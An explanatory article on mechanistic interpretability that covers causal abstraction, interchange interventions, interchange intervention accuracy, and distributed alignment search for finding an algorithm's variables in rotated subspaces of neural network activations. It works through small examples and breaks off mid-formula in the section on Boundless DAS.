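# Mapping an algorithm's variables onto distributed network activations

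## What does it mean for a network to carry a variable of an algorithm?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Nobody writes down the steps by which the trained network turns an input into an output. Anyone with access to the network can inspect every weight and intermediate number, but a list of millions of numbers explains little. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover an intelligible algorithm from these numbers. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, place the field's hypotheses at what the vision scientist David Marr called the algorithmic level, which is above the individual weights and below a record of which inputs give which outputs.

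An algorithm has variables, such as a running total or a yes/no flag. A claim that a network runs a certain algorithm therefore needs a mapping from those variables to the network's internal activity, specifying where each variable is located and how to read its value there. In the easiest case, each variable has its own neurons. Often, though, a variable's value is spread across many neurons that also carry other variables, and researchers then call the mapping distributed. The basic test of a mapping is the same in both cases, but it is simplest to learn when each variable has its own neurons.

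### Networks and algorithms as causal models

A neuron holds one number, its activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, write this as $h_{\ell+1} = f_\ell(h_\ell)$, where $h_\ell$ is the list of activations in layer $\ell$. This list, called the layer's hidden state, is a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and has a separate hidden state at each layer for each token position.

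A causal model represents the algorithm as a set of variables. Each variable has a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a rule that computes its value from the values of certain other variables, called its parents. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its child gives a graph that runs from inputs through intermediate variables to an output.

The standard small example is hierarchical equality, a task that psychologists have long used to test relational reasoning. The input is four objects *w*, *x*, *y*, *z*, and the correct answer is the truth value of (*w* = *x*) = (*y* = *z*). It is True if both pairs match or neither does. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) have the answer True, and (A, B, C, C) has the answer False. The natural algorithm has two intermediate variables:

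- *Left* is True if *w* = *x*.
- *Right* is True if *y* = *z*.

The output is True if *Left* = *Right*.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compares the natural algorithm with two others that also give the right answer on every possible input. One computes only *Left* as an intermediate value and leaves the comparison of *y* with *z* to the last step. The other only carries the identity of the first object forward and does all the comparing in the last step. A network that gives the right answer on every input agrees with all three algorithms, so testing it on more inputs cannot distinguish between them.

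### Swapping a variable's value

The algorithms do behave differently when someone changes an intermediate value. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its mechanism, and recomputes everything downstream. The most useful kind is the interchange intervention. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines it as running the model on one input, the base, with certain variables set to the values they would have had on another input, the source.

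For example, with the base (A, A, B, C), *Left* is True and *Right* is False, so the output is False. With the source (C, A, B, B), *Left* is False and *Right* is True, so the output is again False. If we swap the source's value of *Right* into the base, *Left* stays True, *Right* becomes True, and the output is True. Neither input gives that output by itself, so copying the source's output could not have produced it.

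A different swap distinguishes two of the rival algorithms. The base is still (A, A, B, C), but the source is now (D, D, E, F). In the natural algorithm, swapping *Left* replaces True with True, so the output stays False. In the algorithm that carries only the first object, the swap replaces A with D. The last step then compares D with A and B with C, finds that neither pair matches, and outputs True. If a researcher has found neurons that hold either *Left* or the identity of *w*, running this swap on them gives evidence about which one they hold, which ordinary testing cannot provide.

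The rival that has only *Left* gives the same output as the natural algorithm on any swap of *Left*, because the two differ only in whether *Right* exists as a separate intermediate value. To tell them apart, the researcher also has to look for *Right*.

### Aligning the variables with the network

In a network the operation is the same, except that the experimenter overwrites activations and needs to know which ones. An alignment specifies, for each variable *X* of the algorithm, a set of network parts, $\Pi_X$, and a function, $\tau_X$, that turns the activations of those parts into a value of *X*.

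The 2025 paper by Geiger and colleagues includes a network whose weights they wrote by hand so that the correct alignment was known in advance. Its first hidden layer has eight neurons. The first four depend on the difference between *w* and *x* and are all zero exactly when the two objects match. The other four depend on *y* and *z* in the same way. So $\Pi_{Left}$ is the first four neurons, $\Pi_{Right}$ is the last four, and each reading function returns True when its four neurons are all zero.

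An alignment is correct if intervening and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening. Write $\mathcal{L}$ for the low-level model (the network), $\mathcal{H}$ for the high-level model (the algorithm), and $I \leftarrow i$ for the act of setting the network parts $I$ to the activations $i$. The condition is

$$\tau(\mathcal{L}_{I \leftarrow i}(x)) = \mathcal{H}_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}(\tau(x))$$

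for every input *x* and every intervention that the alignment can translate. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe requirements of this kind as two routes that must end in the same place. Take the swap of *Right* from before. On the left-hand route, the experimenter runs the network on (A, A, B, C), overwrites the last four hidden neurons with the zeros they show on (C, A, B, B), lets the later layers finish, and reads the output: True. On the right-hand route, the zeros translate into *Right* = True, and the algorithm with that setting also outputs True.

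A single agreement is weak evidence, but this network is small enough to check every case. With three kinds of object there are 81 inputs, so there are 6,561 pairs of base and source for swapping one variable, and 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources for swapping both. The code that accompanies the paper confirms that the condition holds in every case.

For a trained network, we know $\tau$ in advance only for the inputs and outputs, where it follows from how people encode and read them. For the variables in between, Geiger and colleagues construct $\tau$ from ordinary runs by mapping the activations that the chosen neurons take on an input to the value that the variable takes on the same input. If two inputs produce identical activations but different values of the variable, the construction fails, and the proposed alignment is wrong. The construction also makes swaps convenient.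 The new activations come from a real run on the source input, so the experimenter already knows which value they should stand for and need not write $\tau$ out as a formula.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Trained networks rarely satisfy the condition perfectly, so researchers measure how close they come. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. When base and source are always the same input, the swaps change nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* introduced the measure, and recent work such as *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses it to measure how faithfully an algorithm describes a network.

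The table below invents six swaps of *Left* in an imaginary network that solves hierarchical equality without error.

| Base | Source | Output before swap | *Left* after swap | *Right* (from base) | Algorithm after swap | Network after swap | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A, B, C) | (B, C, A, A) | False | False | False | True | True | yes |
| (A, A, B, B) | (A, C, B, B) | True | False | True | False | False | yes |
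| (A, B, C, C) | (B, B, A, C) | False | True | True | True | False | no |
| (A, B, A, C) | (C, C, A, B) | True | True | False | False | True | no |
| (A, A, B, C) | (C, C, A, A) | False | True | False | False | False | yes |
| (B, C, A, A) | (A, C, B, B) | False | False | True | False | False | yes |

Four of the six match, so IIA is 4/6, or about 67 per cent. This overstates how good the alignment is. In the last two rows, the source and base have the same value of *Left*, so the swap should not change the output, and neurons with no influence on anything would also have matched. If half of all swaps are like this, such neurons would reach an IIA of 50 per cent on this task. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) guards against this by singling out "impactful pairs", those where the swap changes the algorithm's output. The network gets two of the table's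 four impactful pairs right. Both failures came when True replaced False, so a researcher could investigate those cases next.

### Why reading a value is not enough

Probing is an older way to look for a variable, and it takes less work. A researcher records hidden states on many inputs, labels each with the variable's value, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the hidden state. If the classifier succeeds on new inputs, the hidden state contains information about the variable, but the network may not use that information.

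The 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues illustrates the gap with a tiny network that adds three numbers *i*, *j* and *k*. The hypothesis is that the network first computes *i* + *j* and then adds *k*. Its three hidden units hold *i* + *j*, *i* + *j* + *k*, and *k*. A probe reads *i* + *j* from the first unit without error, but the output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so only the second unit affects the output.

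A swap with base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6) changes the algorithm's partial sum from 3 to 9 and its output from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. When the experimenter makes the same swap in the network, replacing 3 with 9 in the first unit, the output is still 6. The unit does contain the partial sum, as the probe indicated, but it plays no part in producing the output.

The same paper found a similar gap in a network that wasn't built to demonstrate it. The researchers trained BERT, a Google language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. One variable of their algorithm was the logical relation between the two sentences' object nouns, including their adjectives but excluding words such as "no" or "every" (for example, how "odd idea" relates to "idea"). Probes found this relation at nearly every location they examined, and the result was qualitatively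 the same after the researchers discounted what a probe of the same design could learn from arbitrary labels. The researchers also ran swaps between 1,000 sentence pairs, covering all million ordered combinations, and found only a few locations where the information affected the answer.

The contrast was weaker for relations between single words, such as two nouns, where probes and swaps showed similar trends. The swaps partly supported the algorithm, since the match held only on subsets of the examples. They were still a much more discriminating test than the probes, so it is better to follow a successful probe with a swap than to rely on the probe alone.

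### Constructive abstraction

An algorithm is a constructive abstraction of a network when each of its variables has its own non-overlapping set of neurons and the two routes always agree. Beckers and Halpern's definition, which applies to causal models in general, divides the low-level variables into one cell for each high-level variable, plus a cell of leftovers that the high-level model leaves out. The value of each high-level variable depends only on its own cell. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls constructive abstraction a central and perhaps the paradigmatic notion of causal abstraction, and the strongest that Beckers and Halpern define.

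Their example of such grouping is an election with 99 voters, sorted into three blocs of 33. The high-level model drops the individual votes and keeps each bloc's total. Setting all 33 votes in a bloc fixes its total, so this intervention has a clear counterpart in the high-level model, but setting one vote has no obvious counterpart because the total still depends on the other 32. Similarly, the alignment for a network translates interventions on whole cells, and changing one neuron in a cell may correspond to nothing in the algorithm.

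Beckers and Halpern warn that replacing several variables with their sum is legitimate only if all settings with the same sum have the same consequences. For a network, this means that any two activation patterns that $\tau$ maps to the same value must have the same effect on the rest of the computation, as measured by the algorithm's variables.

Geiger and colleagues extended the definition to neural networks in 2021, using interchange interventions to test it. The definition appealed to them partly because it allows the algorithm to be much simpler than the network's wiring. In a fully connected network, the neurons for *Left* receive input from all four objects, but the alignment can still hold as long as *y* and *z* don't affect what those neurons contribute.

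The requirement that variables occupy separate neurons is harder to defend. Geiger and colleagues call alignments that meet it localist, and they argued in 2023 that there is no reason to assume in advance that a trained network will have such an alignment. A variable can be present and in use without having its own neurons if it occupies a direction that becomes a coordinate only after the hidden state is rotated.

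## Why can a variable be missed when it is looked for in individual neurons?

A localist alignment can assign many neurons to one variable and treat many activation patterns as one value, as the alignment for the handwritten hierarchical equality network does with *Left*. In their 2025 paper, Geiger and colleagues call the grouping of neurons variable merge and the grouping of patterns value merge. To show why merging values is often right, they borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A bird trained to peck at anything red will peck at a crimson target, but it would also have pecked at a scarlet one, so "crimson" is too specific a description of what makes it peck.

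The only other operation a localist alignment needs is marginalisation, which drops the neurons that no variable uses. Geiger and colleagues prove that every such alignment is a combination of dropping neurons, grouping neurons and grouping values. None of these operations can divide a neuron between two variables. This matters when each variable involves several neurons and each of those neurons is involved in several variables. If two neurons both carry a part of *p* and a part of *q*, assigning both to *p* leaves none for *q*, and assigning one to each gives each variable a neuron that mixes the two. Training does not rule this arrangement out, because it compares the network's outputs with the right answers and does not specify which hidden neuron should hold which intermediate value.

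### Turning the axes

A hidden state with two neurons can be drawn as a point on graph paper, with the first neuron's activation as the distance across and the second's as the distance up. The activations (1, 2) are then the point one unit across and two units up. The pair of axes is called a basis, and the basis with one axis per neuron is the standard basis.

We can lay a second pair of axes over the same paper, with the same origin but turned. Suppose the new axes point in the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), which are at right angles and have length one. To get the point's coordinate on a new axis, we multiply matching entries and add:

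- on the first new axis, 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 2;
- on the second new axis, −0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.

The point with coordinates (1, 2) on the neuron axes has coordinates (2, 1) on the new axes. Rotating the axes changes the point's coordinates without moving the point, and rotating them back recovers the original coordinates exactly. Each new axis is a line through the origin, which is the simplest kind of subspace. In a larger hidden state, a variable may need a plane or a higher-dimensional subspace.

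Suppose the network stores a variable *A* on the first new axis and a variable *B* on the second, with *A* = 2 and *B* = 1. To set *A* to 0 without changing *B*, an experimenter must move the hidden state to (−0.6, 0.8), which changes both neurons. If the experimenter instead sets the first neuron to 0 and leaves the second at 2, *A* becomes 1.2 and *B* becomes 1.6, rather than the intended 0 and 1.

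### A network that computes "p and q"

Geiger and colleagues built a small network in 2023 to show how this can mislead an experimenter. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ stand for *p* and *q*, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The network has two hidden neurons and one output:

$$H_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2\sin 20^\circ$$
$$H_2 = x_1\sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ$$
$$O = H_1 + H_2 - 1.8$$

An output above 0 counts as true. Since cos 20° is about 0.940 and sin 20° is about 0.342, the four possible inputs give these values:

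| Input (*p*, *q*) | $H_1$ | $H_2$ | $O$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | false |
| (0, 1) | −0.342 | 0.940 | −1.20 | false |
| (1, 0) | 0.940 | 0.342 | −0.52 | false |
| (1, 1) | 0.598 | 1.282 | 0.08 | true |

The network is always right. When plotted, its four hidden states are the corners of a unit square rotated by 20°. The value of *p* changes along one side of the square, and the value of *q* changes along an adjacent side.

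The proposed algorithm copies *p* into one variable and *q* into a second, and outputs true if both are true. The natural localist alignment matches the first variable to $H_1$ and the second to $H_2$. One test of this alignment takes the first variable's value from the source input (1, 1) and puts it into the run on the base input (0, 1). In the algorithm, the first variable becomes true and the second stays true, so the output is true. In the network, the same swap replaces the base's $H_1$ of −0.342 with the source's 0.598 and keeps the base's $H_2$ of 0.940. The output is 0.598 + 0.940 − 1.8, or about −0.26, which is false.

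The swap fails because it moves only part of *p* and also brings in part of *q*. Making *p* true should add 0.940 to $H_1$ and 0.342 to $H_2$, but the experimenter did not change $H_2$, so the second contribution is missing.

The rotated swap has three steps. First, the experimenter undoes the 20° turn by computing

$$Y_1 = H_1\cos 20^\circ + H_2\sin 20^\circ$$
$$Y_2 = -H_1\sin 20^\circ + H_2\cos 20^\circ$$

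for both inputs. These coordinates are simply $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the base is at (0, 1) and the source at (1, 1). Second, the experimenter swaps the first coordinate, which turns the base's (0, 1) into (1, 1). Third, the experimenter rotates back, which gives the activations 0.598 and 1.282. The output is about 0.08, which is true, as in the algorithm.

### All sixteen swaps

Four inputs give sixteen pairs of base and source. The next table shows the network's output when the experimenter swaps the neuron $H_1$.

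| Base | Source (0, 0) | Source (0, 1) | Source (1, 0) | Source (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1.80 | −2.14 | −0.86 | −1.20 |
| (1, 0) | −1.46 | −1.80 | −0.52 | −0.86 |
| (0, 1) | −0.86 | −1.20 | 0.08 | **−0.26** |
| (1, 1) | −0.52 | −0.86 | 0.42 | 0.08 |

After the swap, the algorithm has the source's *p* and the base's *q*, so it outputs true in the four cells at the bottom right and false everywhere else. The network's output differs only in the bold cell, which gives the neuron swap an IIA of 15/16, or about 94 per cent.

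The rotated swap agrees with the algorithm in all sixteen cases because the edited hidden state is always the one the network computes for an ordinary input with the source's *p* and the base's *q*. The network handles every ordinary input correctly.

A score of 15/16 looks like near success, but most of the agreement is cheap. Only four of the sixteen swaps change the algorithm's output, and the neuron swap gets three of those right. A neuron with no effect on anything would match the algorithm in the other twelve cases and score 75 per cent. The numbers behind the answers are also less accurate than the answers. Compared with the rotated swap, the neuron swap shifts the output by

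$$0.342 \times \big[(b_1 + b_2) - (s_1 + s_2)\big]$$

where $(b_1, b_2)$ is the base and $(s_1, s_2)$ is the source. The shift is zero only when both inputs contain the same number of 1s, which happens in six pairs. In the other ten the output is wrong, but it crosses the threshold only once, and IIA counts only crossings.

The only other way to give each variable its own neuron is to assign $H_2$ to the first variable and $H_1$ to the second. This does not help, because swapping the first variable then matches the algorithm in only 11 of the 16 cases. An experimenter who tried every localist alignment would conclude that the network does not quite implement the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues call this conclusion spurious because it comes from an arbitrary choice of basis.

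How often a swap in the wrong basis fails depends on how the rest of the network uses the hidden state. Geiger and colleagues (2025) use a variant with the same 20° angle but a stricter last step, which undoes the rotation, adds the two values and outputs true only if the sum is exactly 2. In that network, the neuron swap fails on three pairs instead of one, while a rotated swap still never fails.

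### The general definition

A rotated swap works in the same way for a hidden state of any size. Write $h_b$ and $h_s$ for the hidden states on the base and the source, and $R$ for the rotation. Geiger and colleagues define a distributed interchange intervention, which for a single source replaces $h_b$ with

$$h' = R^{-1}\big(\mathrm{Proj}_0(R\,h_b) + \mathrm{Proj}_1(R\,h_s)\big)$$

$\mathrm{Proj}_1$ keeps only the coordinates assigned to the variable, and $\mathrm{Proj}_0$ keeps the others. The sum therefore has the source's values on the variable's coordinates and the base's values elsewhere, and $R^{-1}$ turns this sum back into activations that the next layer can use. With several sources, the values on each variable's coordinates come from that variable's own source.

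Sutter and colleagues state the definition without assuming a rotation. It has two parts:

1. An alignment map $\phi$ is an invertible function that re-expresses each layer's hidden state as an equally long list of new coordinates. It treats each layer separately, which preserves the order in which the network computes things.
2. A partition divides the new coordinates into non-overlapping blocks. Each variable of the algorithm gets a block with at least one coordinate, and a further block holds the coordinates that no variable uses. For each variable, a function reads its value from its own block.

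The algorithm is a distributed abstraction of the network if, under some mapping of this form, every intervention on the algorithm has a counterpart in the network with the same effect. In practice, researchers test a weaker condition, limited to interventions with values that actual inputs can produce, directly or through earlier swaps of the same kind.

This is constructive abstraction with an added first step, in which $\phi$ maps the hidden state to new coordinates. If $\phi$ leaves the hidden state unchanged, the new coordinates are the neurons and the alignment is localist. Otherwise, the blocks of coordinates still don't overlap, but different blocks can depend on the same neurons. In the conjunction network, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are separate coordinates, and each depends on both neurons.

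The map must be invertible so that the experimenter can get back to activations after editing. An invertible map also discards no information. Geiger and colleagues show in their 2025 paper that an invertible translation of a causal model describes the same causal process at the same level of detail. Any simplification comes afterwards, when the partition drops and groups coordinates and the reading functions merge values.

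The conjunction network's two variables take up both of its dimensions. A language model's hidden state is much larger and carries a lot of information that a small algorithm leaves out. A swap keeps the base input's values on the coordinates that the algorithm's variables don't use, so the network can continue processing that input with one variable changed.

### Distributed patterns before deep learning

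The idea that units represent things jointly is much older than today's networks. In January 1982 a discussion group on network models of the mind began meeting at the University of California, San Diego. It became the PDP Research Group, and its work led to Rumelhart and McClelland's two-volume *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986).

In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) contrasted two ways of using a network's units. A local representation has one unit for each entity. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many entities. They thought the strength of distributed representations was their efficient use of simple, neuron-like units, and counted automatic generalisation among their most interesting properties. If the patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas are similar, then adjusting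 the weights to record that chimpanzees like onions also makes the network more likely to treat gorillas as liking onions. A network with one unit per animal needs some extra process to do this. They also suggested that distributed representations are one way of implementing more abstract, symbolic accounts of thought, and warned against treating the two as rivals. Causal abstraction describes a similar relation between a network and an algorithm.

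Their scheme is less distributed than the conjunction network, though. If chimpanzees and onions are alternative patterns over the same units, the network can't easily represent both at once. They therefore gave each role its own module, so one group of units holds whoever does the liking and another holds whatever is liked. In a causal model, the role would be the variable and whatever fills it would be the value. The values are distributed patterns, but each variable has its own units, so a localist alignment would find it.

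When variables share units, finding them also requires changing the basis, an idea Geiger and colleagues credit to Paul Smolensky, another contributor to the 1986 volumes. By their account, Smolensky described distributed representations as patterns formed by linear combinations of unit vectors, and proposed that a basis not aligned with individual neurons could reveal interpretable structure. Distributed alignments combine this proposal with interventions, which let the experimenter test whether the network uses that structure.

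A network can follow explicit rules even when its symbols share units. Touretzky and Hinton built a working interpreter for if-then rules in which many units represent each symbol and each unit helps represent many symbols. They acknowledged that manipulating symbols is harder in this form than with one unit per symbol.

### Are neurons ever special?

The choice of basis is arbitrary in the conjunction network because the network is linear. You could rotate the hidden layer by any angle and adjust the output weights to compensate without changing the network's behaviour. Most networks lack this symmetry because they apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. ReLU, a common choice, replaces negative activations with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. Rotating a hidden state and then applying ReLU generally gives a different result from applying ReLU first.

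Adding ReLU to the hidden layer of the conjunction network raises $H_1$ from −0.342 to 0 on the input (0, 1) and leaves $H_2$ at 0.940. Undoing the rotation now gives about (0.32, 0.88) instead of (0, 1), so the coordinate for *p* now depends partly on *q*. If *p* and *q* each had their own neuron, ReLU would leave their values of 0 and 1 unchanged. The rotated swaps, done after ReLU, would still give the right answer in all sixteen cases, but the smallest margin above the threshold would fall from about 0.08 to less than 0.01. Functions like ReLU may therefore favor networks whose variables line up with their neurons.

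Sutter and colleagues define the privileged bases hypothesis as the view that neurons form special bases for encoding information, and they describe most of the evidence for it as indirect. Several research groups have found outlier dimensions, which are individual neurons with unusually extreme activations. If the network had no preferred basis, we would expect an extreme value to lie along an arbitrary direction and so involve many neurons. More direct evidence came in 2015, when Andrej Karpathy showed that a single neuron in a language model could carry meaningful information.

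This evidence makes it reasonable to check individual neurons, especially just after a nonlinear function, but not safe to check only neurons. An outlier dimension suggests that the neurons' axes matter to the network in some way, but not that any particular variable lies along one of them. Other neurons are polysemantic, meaning they help represent several concepts. Geiger and colleagues (2025) argue that the right units of analysis should be determined by experiment for each network.

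A search over rotations can still find the localist answer, in which a variable has its own neuron, because rotating by 0° is one of the options. The conjunction network had only one angle to choose, and the weights were enough to determine it. But a rotation of 768 neurons, the width of the hidden state in the standard BERT model, has 294,528 independent angles, so researchers use gradient descent to learn it.

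## How does distributed alignment search find a variable's subspace?

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses gradient descent to learn a rotation that isolates the variable. It starts with a random rotation and performs interchange interventions, swapping the variable's coordinates between inputs. The difference between the network's answers and the algorithm's measures how badly the rotation isolates the variable. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the rotation slightly to reduce this error.

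Trying sets of neurons one after another soon becomes impossible. Geiger and colleagues estimated that testing every set of 32 neurons among the 768 in one layer of BERT would take about 2 × 10⁵⁸ seconds. Distributed alignment search (DAS) took 1,105 seconds on the same task.

### The procedure

1. Choose an algorithm, one of its variables, a site in the network (a layer and, in a language model, a token position), and the number of dimensions *k* that the variable may occupy.
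2. Draw many pairs of inputs, each with a base and a source. For each pair, make the interchange intervention in the algorithm and use its answer as the pair's label.
3. Freeze the network, so that training cannot change its weights.
4. Run the network on both inputs and record the two hidden states at the site. Rotate both, swap the *k* coordinates, and rotate back.
5. Put the edited hidden state into the run on the base and let the later layers finish.
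6. Compare the output with the label and adjust the rotation to reduce the error.
7. After many rounds of steps 4 to 6, measure IIA on new pairs.

DAS takes its error from interchange intervention training, an earlier method that changes a network's weights until the network follows a chosen algorithm. DAS keeps the weights frozen, so it searches for a variable already in the network rather than building one in.

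The algorithm computes the labels, so they need no manual annotation. For hierarchical equality, Geiger and colleagues generated 640,000 training pairs and 19,200 test pairs, and training took less than ten minutes on one graphics card. They ran each search three times with different random seeds and kept the best result, since gradient descent can get stuck on a mediocre rotation. Their main tables show IIA on the training pairs, and plots in the appendix also show accuracy on unseen pairs. Accuracy on unseen pairs is the better test, because a rotation with many thousands of parameters may fit peculiarities of its training pairs.

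### The swap as a projection

The swap in step 4 does not require the whole rotation. Let $Q$ be a matrix whose *k* columns are the variable's axes, written as directions in the space of neurons. The columns are orthonormal, which means that each has length one and any two are at right angles. The edited hidden state is then

$$h' = h_b + QQ^\top(h_s - h_b)$$

This formula is easiest to read from the right. Multiplying $h_s - h_b$, the difference between the source's and base's hidden states, by $Q^\top$ measures how much of the difference lies along each of the variable's axes. Multiplying by $Q$ then turns those *k* numbers back into changes to the neurons. Together, these steps remove any part of the difference at right angles to the subspace. The result is the same as rotating, swapping and rotating back, because the inverse of a rotation matrix is its transpose. This makes $R^{-1}\mathrm{Proj}_1R$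 equal to $QQ^\top$ and $R^{-1}\mathrm{Proj}_0R$ equal to $I - QQ^\top$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

In the conjunction network, *p* lies along a single axis, so $Q$ is the column (0.940, 0.342). Suppose the base is (0, 1), with hidden state (−0.342, 0.940), and the source is (1, 0), with hidden state (0.940, 0.342). Subtracting the base's hidden state from the source's gives (1.282, −0.598), whose component along $Q$ is 0.940 × 1.282 − 0.342 × 0.598, or 1. The swap adds $Q$ once to the base's hidden state, which gives (0.598, 1.282), the network's usual hidden state for (1, 1). The inputs also differ in *q*, but that part of the difference is at right angles to $Q$.

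With several variables and a separate source for each, the changes add up:

$$h' = h_b + \sum_{j} Q_jQ_j^\top(h_{s_j} - h_b)$$

Here every column of one $Q_j$ is orthogonal to every column of the others. When Geiger and colleagues trained a rotation for two variables, they chose at random whether to swap both or only one, so the rotation had to work in either case.

DAS finds a subspace but not a particular set of axes within it. If a variable occupies a plane, rotating the two columns of $Q$ within that plane leaves $QQ^\top$, and therefore every swap, unchanged.

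### The error that training reduces

IIA would be a poor objective for gradient descent because it changes only when an answer flips. In the conjunction network, swapping *p* along any direction between about 14° and 23° gives the right answer on all sixteen pairs. IIA is 100 per cent throughout that range, so it does not show that the exact direction is 20°. At 15°, for example, the swap also transfers a little of *q*, but not enough to move any output across the threshold.

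DAS instead uses cross-entropy, which depends on the probabilities behind the answers. Write $p_Q(y \mid b, s)$ for the probability that the network assigns to answer $y$ after the swap, and $y^*$ for the label. Over $n$ pairs, the loss is

$$L(Q) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_Q(y_i^* \mid b_i, s_i)$$

A pair contributes about 0.11 to the sum if the network gives the label a probability of 0.9, and about 2.30 if it gives the label 0.1. To compute the gradient, the software works backwards from the loss through the frozen later layers to $Q$. In outline, for one variable:

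```
freeze the network
Q = random matrix with k orthonormal columns
for each batch of (base, source, label):
    h_b = hidden state at the site on base
    h_s = hidden state at the site on source
    h_new = h_b + Q Qᵀ (h_s − h_b)
    p = output probabilities on base, with h_new at the site
    loss = average of −log p[label]
    update Q to reduce loss, keeping its columns orthonormal
measure IIA on held-out pairs
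```

### Why the axes stay at right angles

Keeping the axes orthonormal makes the change of coordinates a rotation, which is easy to reverse because its matrix only needs to be transposed, while a general change of coordinates requires inverting a large matrix. Geiger and colleagues call the constraint crucial because it lets the search rotate the hidden state but not rescale it. As a result, the edited hidden state is never further from the base's hidden state than the source's is.

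If the axes are not perpendicular, swapping one coordinate can move a hidden state further than the distance between the two original states. Suppose two axes point along (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), and two hidden states differ by (0, 1). Measured along these axes, the difference is −10 on the first and +10 on the second. Swapping only the first coordinate therefore moves the hidden state ten units, even though the two states were one unit apart. Perhaps no ordinary input produces a hidden state near the result, in which case we would learn little about how the network normally works from its behaviour there.

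Keeping the axes at right angles also means that changing the hidden state within one variable's subspace changes nothing along the others, and the experimenter can make the swap knowing only $Q$. If the axes were slanted, the swap would also depend on the directions of the remaining axes. Needing only $Q$ saves a lot of computation. Geiger and colleagues note that a two-dimensional subspace of a 512-dimensional hidden state takes about 1,024 numbers to describe, while the full rotation takes about 262,000. A full rotation of all the token positions in a BERT input at once would take about 15.4 billion.

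DAS assumes that the variable lies in a linear subspace orthogonal to those of the other variables. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that some variables may need a non-linear map, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements from methods that use one.

### What the researcher still chooses

The researcher chooses the algorithm, the site and the number of dimensions, and gradient descent finds only the directions. A bad choice of any of these three can make a variable seem absent, so one low score is weak evidence that a network lacks it. Geiger and colleagues searched for both equality relations together in a hierarchical equality network with 16 neurons per layer. As they raised the subspace size setting from 1 to 2 to 8, interchange intervention accuracy rose from 0.88 to 0.97 to 1.00 in the first layer but stayed at 0.50 in the third.

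The usual remedy is to repeat the search in many places. For *MIB*, their benchmark of interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained DAS at each layer and at a few hand-picked token positions. They also compared DAS, which learns new directions, with a method that selects existing neurons. One variable was the position of the right option in multiple-choice science questions. Averaged over layers, DAS reached an IIA of 76 and 74 per cent in two language models, against 63 and 69 per cent for selecting neurons. For the carried digit in addition, DAS scored 54 per cent against 47 in one model, and 31 per cent against 33 in the other. DAS was the best method overall, but its advantage depends on the variable and the model.

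### How the pairs determine which variable is found

DAS knows about the variable only through the labels. If two variables give the same label on every pair, DAS cannot distinguish them.

Multiple-choice questions provide a simple case. Mueller and colleagues propose an algorithm that first works out the position of the right option and then looks up the letter printed there. Position and letter are separate variables. Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, illustrate the possible pairs with a question that states that a banana is yellow and asks for its colour. In the base, the options are A red, B blue, C yellow and D green, so the answer is C. The sources change the order of the colours, the letters, or both:

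| Change in the source | Source's options | Source's answer | Label if position is swapped | Label if letter is swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours reordered | A green, B yellow, C red, D blue | B | B | B |
| New letters | H red, T blue, P yellow, X green | P | C | P |
| Both | H green, T yellow, P red, X blue | T | B | T |

In the first row, the source's correct option is second. Swapping in the source's position makes the algorithm look up the base's second letter, B, which is also the letter it gets by swapping in the source's letter directly. The labels agree in every pair of this kind because the base and source have the same letters in the same order.

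A search for the position using only such pairs would have exactly the same training data as a search for the letter. The two searches would have the same loss for any given $Q$, and adding more pairs of the same kind would not help. The subspace that DAS returned could hold the position, the letter or both. The label is also always the source's own answer, so at a late layer the researcher could get a high score by copying the source's entire hidden state.

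Pairs from the last row separate the two variables, since swapping a subspace for the position should make the network answer B, while swapping one for the letter should make it answer T. Mueller and colleagues warn that naive sampling can leave out crucial cases, and they build their pairs so that swapping different variables should produce different outputs. They also discard pairs if the model gets either input wrong, because a failed swap could then be an ordinary mistake.

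### Learning the size of the subspace

For a hidden state with 1,024 dimensions, a complete search would require running DAS 1,024 times, once for each possible subspace size. In practice, researchers try a few sizes and risk missing the right one. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the size and the rotation together.

The difficulty is that a size is a whole number, and gradient descent needs quantities that it can change by small amounts. Boundless DAS puts the rotated coordinates in order and gives each variable the stretch between two movable boundaries, $a$ and $c$. Coordinate $i$ gets the weight

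$$M_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i-a}{\beta}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{c-i}{\beta}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

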